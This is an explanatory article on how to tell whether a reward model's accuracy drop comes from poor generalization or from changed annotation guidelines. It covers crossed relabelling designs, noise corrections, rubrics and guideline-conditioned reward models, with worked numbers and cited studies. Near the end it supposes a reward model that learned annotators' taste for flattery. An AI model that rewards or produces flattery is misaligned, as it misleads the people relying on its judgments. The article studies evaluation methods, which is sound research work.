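Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picks the right response out of four 84.1% of the time on RewardBench 2 and 46.6% on RMGAP. Guessing gives 25% on both, so the format can't explain the difference. RMGAP may be much harder for this model because the model is bad at adapting to what a prompt asks for, or because the intended response is often debatable. We can't tell which from these scores.

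A second model's score can help show whether a low score comes from a weak model or from unclear labels. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score showed that the older human-labelled sets were more predictable than Tulu 2's score suggested. When every model scores badly, as on RMGAP, this comparison can't separate the two causes.

A change in order is also more informative than a drop that all models share. The Llama version of Skywork's reward model beats the Qwen3 version by 5.7 points on RewardBench 2 but loses to it by 2 points on RMGAP's pairs. If that reversal also appears on new data, the better choice depends on whether a developer cares more about catching errors or matching a requested style.

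## How can a failure to generalize be told apart from a change of instructions?

The most direct way to tell the two apart is to have one group of annotators label the same pairs under both guidelines. Because the prompts and responses stay fixed, they can't explain a difference in the reward model's accuracy between the two sets of labels. Nobody seems to have published the full experiment with human preference labels. Most developers rely on cheaper checks, which reduce noise but rarely separate the two causes.

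### The crossed design

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on dataset A, whose annotators followed guideline 1. The model scores 75% on held-out pairs from A and 62% on pairs from dataset B, whose annotators followed guideline 2. To explain the 13-point drop, the developer draws 1,000 pairs from each dataset and hires one new pool of annotators. Three people label each pair under guideline 1, three others label it under guideline 2, and the majority choice in each group becomes the pair's label under that guideline.

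Chance decides who follows which guideline. Nobody sees the same pair twice, because a person who has already picked one response may stick with it. The answer format is the same throughout, and the annotators don't know which dataset a pair came from. The same reward model might then get these four scores:

| | Labels under guideline 1 | Labels under guideline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from A | 75% | 71% |
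| Pairs from B | 70% | 65% |

The drop now splits into three parts:

- *New prompts and responses:* accuracy falls from 75% to 70% when only the pairs change, a loss of 5 points.
- *New guideline:* it falls from 70% to 65% when only the guideline changes, another 5 points.
- *Noisier labels:* it falls from 65% to 62% when B's original labels replace the new ones, the last 3 points.

Random mistakes in another 10% of B's labels would explain the last step, because 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 35% = 62%. But B's original annotators may also have had different tastes from the new pool. The developer could check by asking some of the original annotators to label their pairs again.

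The split between the guideline's effect and the pairs' effect depends slightly on the order of the steps. If the developer changes the guideline first, that lowers accuracy by 4 points (75% to 71%) and the new pairs lower it by 6 (71% to 65%). Averaging the two orders gives 4.5 points for the guideline and 5.5 for the pairs. A larger difference between the orders could suggest where the guidelines conflict. If changing the guideline had no effect on A's pairs but lowered accuracy by 10 points on B's, the two guidelines would probably conflict over a kind of request that only B contains.

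As in the cross-dataset tests described earlier, training a model on other pairs from B, relabeled under guideline 1, can show how much of the accuracy lost on new pairs comes from harder comparisons. If this model scores 71% on the B test pairs, harder comparisons account for about 4 of the 5 points lost and a failure to generalize for only 1. This check is expensive because it requires relabeling a whole training set.

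The new labels also show how often the guidelines conflict, whichever reward model the developer tests. Some labels would differ even if the guideline stayed the same, so the developer needs a second group that repeats the task under one guideline. Suppose the labels for B's pairs differ between guidelines 20% of the time, and differ between two groups following the same guideline 10% of the time. If the noise is equal under both guidelines and unrelated to where they conflict, then

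share of labels the guideline reverses = (0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 12.5%

Without the repeat group, the developer would have reported 20%.

Some studies already include a repeat of this kind. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three answer formats and had annotators relabel 10% of their examples after a week. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of a scoring rubric without changing their meaning. It also had each language model judge repeat the original task, to measure how much its scores varied when the rubric stayed the same. Renumbering changed scores more than repetition did, but the size of the effect varied widely between judges.

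*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a design close to one row of the table, with language models as judges. Five models judged the same pairs under a standard rubric, a strict one under which any material error is grounds for rejection, and one that requires checking the evidence first. They saw each pair in both orders, which gave 30 judgments per pair. Human studies should vary the order too, so that a habit of picking the first response isn't mistaken for an effect of the guideline.

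The full design takes 12,000 labels for 2,000 pairs, not counting repeats. With 1,000 pairs per dataset, the margin of error is about 3 points for the guideline step and 4 for the new-pairs step. The guideline step is more precise because it compares labels on the same pairs. An experiment of this size can detect a 5-point loss, but not a 1-point difference between the two orders.

### Studies that relabelled existing data

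Few studies have relabelled existing preference data, and the ones below don't give a clean count of how many labels a new guideline reversed.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest effort. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. For some of these pairs, language models wrote a guideline specific to each request, and people or other models then judged the responses again. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and discarded the other 14 million. When they added some of the discarded pairs to the training data with the labels reversed, the reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%.

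This is good evidence that many of the original labels conflicted with the benchmarks' standards. It doesn't mean new guidelines reversed 35% of the labels. The researchers kept many pairs without judging them again because a reward model already agreed with the label. They also changed the annotators and their tools along with the guidelines.

A smaller experiment in the same paper was meant to separate these changes. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding pairs that people had checked without extra help raised it to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when people saw a guideline and a description of the request, and 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. Each condition used different pairs, and models trained on the three sets before any checking differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from the guidelines could therefore be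 due to chance, but the gain from the full procedure is more convincing.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, though not on preference data. Its researchers refined their guidelines for inferring a speaker's characteristics from text, then relabelled roughly 2,400 to 3,000 texts per characteristic. Agreement between the old and new labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was relatively high for "elderly" and "meat-eater" but low for "child" and "serious". A new guideline for preference data may similarly leave preferences about accuracy unchanged while reversing many about tone, and a single overall percentage would hide this. But the texts came from a subset chosen for disagreement, so the labels probably changed more than they would have in a random sample.

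### Cheaper checks on the labels

Developers can report accuracy separately for agreed and disputed pairs. Suppose a model gets 80% of agreed pairs and 55% of disputed pairs right in each of two datasets. Its overall accuracy would be about 70% if 39% of the pairs were disputed, the share that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref. It would be 74% if 24% were disputed, as in HelpSteer2, even though the model generalizes equally well to both datasets.

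If accuracy falls on pairs where annotators agree, noise is a less likely cause, but a new guideline could still be responsible. Annotators can unanimously pick one response under the first guideline and the other under the second, and the pair would count as agreed in both datasets.

Dividing accuracy by the accuracy ceiling adjusts for disagreement, but it inflates scores on noisy data. A model that guesses at random reaches 83% of a 60% ceiling but only 56% of a 90% ceiling. Measuring from chance is better. With a ceiling of 74%, a score of 62% is halfway between guessing and the best possible score, because (62 − 50) / (74 − 50) = 0.5. This measure still can't detect a change of guideline, because the ceiling would be 100% if a second guideline reversed every label and annotators all agreed on the new labels.

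Another option is to keep only pairs on which all annotators agree. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for PrincipleBench, a test of whether reward models can apply a stated principle. Yasunaga and colleagues used a looser filter for the comparisons in Multimodal RewardBench, dropping a pair when three annotators gave three different answers or most of them called it a tie.

Strict filters remove many of the cases where the guideline matters most. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot ignores a user's stored preferences when it should. For example, it should ignore a taste for jokes when writing to a court clerk. The benchmark leaves out cases where the right answer might vary between cultures, much as RewardBench 2 leaves out disputed safety requests.

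Unanimous votes can also be misleading when there are few annotators. If a pool splits 60–40 on a pair, three random annotators will all agree 28% of the time. In 23% of those cases, they will pick the response that only 40% of the pool prefers.

### Discussion and written rubrics

Annotators can also discuss their disagreements. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with PhD-level training independently ranked long research reports written by AI systems. They initially agreed 63% of the time, and discussion raised this to about 85%. The researchers dropped any case that the annotators couldn't settle.

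As with OpenAI's summary comparisons, agreement may have risen because annotators corrected oversights or because they deferred to confident colleagues. A group can also invent a rule that isn't in the guideline. Higher agreement within one group doesn't show which of these happened. A better test is to have two groups discuss the same pairs separately and see how often they reach the same verdict. Developers should also keep the labels from before the discussion, because they show where the guideline was unclear.

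Writing a rubric first can prevent some of these disputes. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. For each prompt, annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no requirements without seeing the responses, so they couldn't tailor the rubric to a favorite. Two people drafted each rubric, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts.

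Language model judges did much better with these human rubrics than with their own. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, matched the benchmark's labels on 38.8% of pairs with no rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it wrote itself and 84.9% with a human one. Its score without a rubric was below 50% partly because the researchers favored pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gain from human rubrics suggests that many of the judge's apparent mistakes came from applying the wrong criteria.

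However, a rubric can also settle a question that reasonable people disagree about. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required a response to ask for the rate, so a response that assumed 3% and calculated an answer lost. Some users would prefer the calculation, especially if it stated the assumption clearly. The rubric makes the label consistent, but it only moves the disagreement to the writing of the rubric, which involves fewer people. Some rubrics also leave a tie because both responses meet every requirement.

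In *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), legal annotators wrote rubrics based on reference answers, and a program or language model scored the responses. A person then checked each resulting pair, and the researchers kept only those where the person agreed with the automatic label. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed 79.2% of the time with ties included and 83.9% without. Like HelpSteer2's filtered kappas, these rates describe only pairs that passed the filter.

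When a language model writes the criteria, it matters whether they are selected before or after the labels are known. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that principles written by the judges themselves barely helped, while a filtered set improved accuracy. The filter kept principles that led to the label recorded as correct. This is a reasonable way to find useful principles, but it can't show that the labels were right, because any principle that contradicted them would have been filtered out.

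Liu, Zhong and colleagues' error analysis shows how easily a difference in criteria can look like poor judgment. They examined 52 wrong verdicts by language model judges, which had compared reports without seeing the rubrics behind the labels. In 63.5% of these cases, the judge relied on criteria outside the rubric. One task asked about using reinforcement learning to improve small language models. A third of the rubric's weight went to explaining why distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs, works better. All three judges instead chose a report with newer citations and more concrete results. They may have been wrong about what the rubric was meant to reward, but they had not seen it.

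Publishing every annotator's label with the full guideline would let outside researchers investigate such cases. The release should include a pseudonymous ID for each annotator, the date, the answer format and the guideline version. It should also include clarifications sent to annotators during the project, such as Anthropic's Slack message. Publication alone doesn't separate the causes of a drop, but researchers can't run the crossed design later without the guideline text.

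### Reward models that read the guideline

An ordinary reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input, so it can't adjust when the guideline changes. Some newer models also take a written criterion, which developers can change without retraining. If a model that reliably follows new criteria loses accuracy on a test set but recovers when given that set's guideline, the recovery suggests that it had been applying a different standard.

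Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that a model's error on a pair is at most the sum of its error when it is given the true criterion and the change in its answer when it has to infer the criterion. Suppose the correct score gap between A and B is 1.0, and the model predicts 0.7 when it is given the criterion and −0.5 when it has to infer it. Its total error is 1.5, of which 0.3 comes from applying the criterion badly and 1.2 from inferring the wrong one. The total can be smaller than the sum of the two parts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

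Developers have trained these models in several ways. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles, such as favoring clear language without jargon, and used 150 of them for training. Four language models scored and ranked responses under each principle, and an algorithm combined their results into a majority ranking. Reinforcement learning then trained the reward model to write out its reasoning, score the responses and rank them. The reward was higher when the model matched the majority ranking, and the penalty was larger for confusing a very good response with a bad one than for confusing two similar ones.

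Wang, Zeng and colleagues started with people's written comments on HelpSteer3 responses. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgments on principles, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers kept only principles that matched something in the other annotators' comments, which reduced the number from about 1.2 million to 100,000. Their reward model learns to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle.

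Tests of these models are encouraging, but many don't require a model to reverse its preference between the same two responses. On the 50 principles that Yu and colleagues held back, their model was right on 81.9% of pairs, compared with 71.3% for the language model it was built from. A version trained and tested without any principles scored 67.4%, so general quality predicts many of the labels, and the principles account for perhaps 14 or 15 percentage points. The researchers also generated new responses for each principle, so the test doesn't show whether the model would reverse its preference if only the principle changed.

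PrincipleBench has a similar limitation. Its labels cover faults such as incorrect information, repetition and awkward phrasing, which most guidelines would penalize, so a reward model that applies one fixed standard of quality could score well on it.

Pitis and colleagues built a test that avoids this problem. Their dataset has more than 20,000 examples, arranged in pairs with the same two responses but different criteria, so that the preferred response changes. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other is coverage of the economic impact on the food industry. A model that ignores the criterion gets exactly 50% right. Existing models did better when given the criterion but didn't fully use it. After training on such reversals, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

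This is the best evidence here that a reward model can learn to follow a changed instruction. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and the researchers designed them to be easy to judge once the criterion was known. A one-sentence criterion is also much simpler than a real labelling guideline.

Judges without this training can keep the same verdict when their instructions change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubrics for 1,000 health conversations while keeping the responses fixed. A judge that followed the rubric should have changed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed rubrics, and the researchers checked them by hand, so faulty rubrics may explain some of the failures but probably not most. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025)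 found that Qwen3 judges could follow a criterion whether it favored the response most people had preferred or the one most had rejected, but they were less accurate in the second case.

Developers should therefore test a model on pairs whose preferred response is known to reverse between two guidelines before using the model to diagnose a drop in accuracy. A useful measure is the share of these pairs that the model gets right under both guidelines. A model that ignores the guideline scores 0% on this measure, even though its ordinary accuracy on the same test is 50%.

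### Tracking one model over time

A company that revises its guideline between tests can mistake the revision for progress. Suppose version 1 of its reward model scored 72% last year and version 2 scores 75% this year, after the company told annotators to stop rewarding flattery. The apparent gain is 3 points. The company then labels the same pairs under both guidelines and tests both versions:

| | Old guideline | New guideline |
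|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 72% | 77% |
| Version 2 | 74% | 75% |

Version 2 is better by the old standard but worse by the new one, perhaps because it learned the old annotators' taste for flattery more thoroughly. The company could have avoided the confusion by keeping the old guideline for its yearly comparison, or by relabelling last year's pairs under the new one. If it saved both models' scores for each response, it only has to pay for new labels, without running the models again.

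Keeping the old guideline makes the trend easy to interpret, but the company may be tracking a goal it no longer has. Relabelling under the new guideline costs more but keeps the test relevant. When the guideline changes, reporting both sets of scores for at least one round is safest.

Annotators can also change how they apply a fixed guideline, especially as new people join. To check for this, the company can mix a few hundred previously labeled pairs into each new batch without telling the annotators. If the new labels match the old ones less often than repeat labels normally do, the standard has probably drifted. When a language model supplies the labels, the company should keep the same model version and prompt, including the numbering of the scale. The repeated pairs need to stay private so that no version of the model trains on them.
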